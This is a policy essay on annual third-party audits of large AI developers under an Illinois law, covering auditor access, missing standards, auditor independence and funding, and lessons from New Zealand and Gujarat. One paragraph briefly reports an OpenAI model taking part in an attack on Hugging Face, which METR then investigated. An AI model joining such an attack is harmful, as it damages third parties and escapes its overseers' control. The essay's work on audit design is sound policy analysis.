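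Under Illinois's AI safety law, as described in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), large developers must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary, and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

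The Illinois law formally gives auditors good access. They may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which reviewed the bill before the governor signed it. They must also list the people who took part, disclose conflicts of interest and describe their methods. These rules are an improvement on New Zealand, where a certifier could approve a wall without looking inside it. How much they help will depend on who decides what is "reasonably necessary" when a developer refuses to hand over a test result.

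Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there are no agreed standards for AI safety audits yet. In a letter opposing California's auditor registry, four industry groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, professional rules and resources. Companies that might face audits have an interest in saying so, but the committee's staff thought the missing framework was probably the main obstacle to mandatory audits in California, where legislators had repeatedly removed audit requirements from AI bills.

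An Illinois auditor will also check only whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own published framework. If the framework is vague about what the developer must do after a worrying test result, the developer could hold a meeting, release the model unchanged and still pass. The auditor may recommend better internal processes, but under the law, passing does not depend on whether the developer has protected the public.

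Two other proposals would give auditors a larger role. Under the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, verifiers would judge whether a developer's framework is adequate as well as whether the developer follows it. Anthropic proposed that month that outside evaluators examine its most capable models, see its unredacted risk reports and publish any disagreement with its conclusions. Under that plan, a developer that set a lax risk tolerance would at least face public criticism from someone who had seen the evidence.

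### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois, AI developers hire their own auditors, as New Zealand's builders hired their own certifiers. The law requires auditors to be independent, but an auditor that finds too many deviations may not get next year's contract. Anthropic suggested public or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. Anthropic would lose some control over its own auditors under that arrangement, which makes the suggestion more credible.

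AI evaluators may also depend on developers for the resources they need to do an audit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which an OpenAI model took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reposted by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, and METR relied on a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. This doesn't mean that METR went easy on OpenAI, but few evaluators could pay such a bill themselves, so a developer that resented criticism could make the next investigation much harder by withholding the credits.

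A careless auditor may have little to lose. The Illinois penalties that Levi and colleagues describe fall on the developer, and American courts have traditionally been reluctant to let outsiders sue financial auditors for carelessness. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a negligence claim by a lender that had relied on an audit of a company that turned out to be insolvent, though it left open a claim for fraud. Someone injured by an AI system that had passed its audit could face a similar obstacle. New Zealand's certifiers were easier to sue and still did not inspect flashings, so relying on auditors' liability alone would be unwise.

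An experiment in India suggests that changing who picks and pays auditors can make their reports much more truthful. Factories in Gujarat used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this system for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Under the new rules, auditors reported pollution much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

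Pollution readings are easier to recheck than a judgment about whether a model is safe, so the gains might be smaller for AI. But a second auditor could recheck parts of an AI audit by rerunning a sample of the developer's tests and comparing the results. Illinois could also copy the central fund with little new administration, because its emergency management agency can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the law. The legislature would have to let the agency use those fees to hire auditors and assign them to developers.
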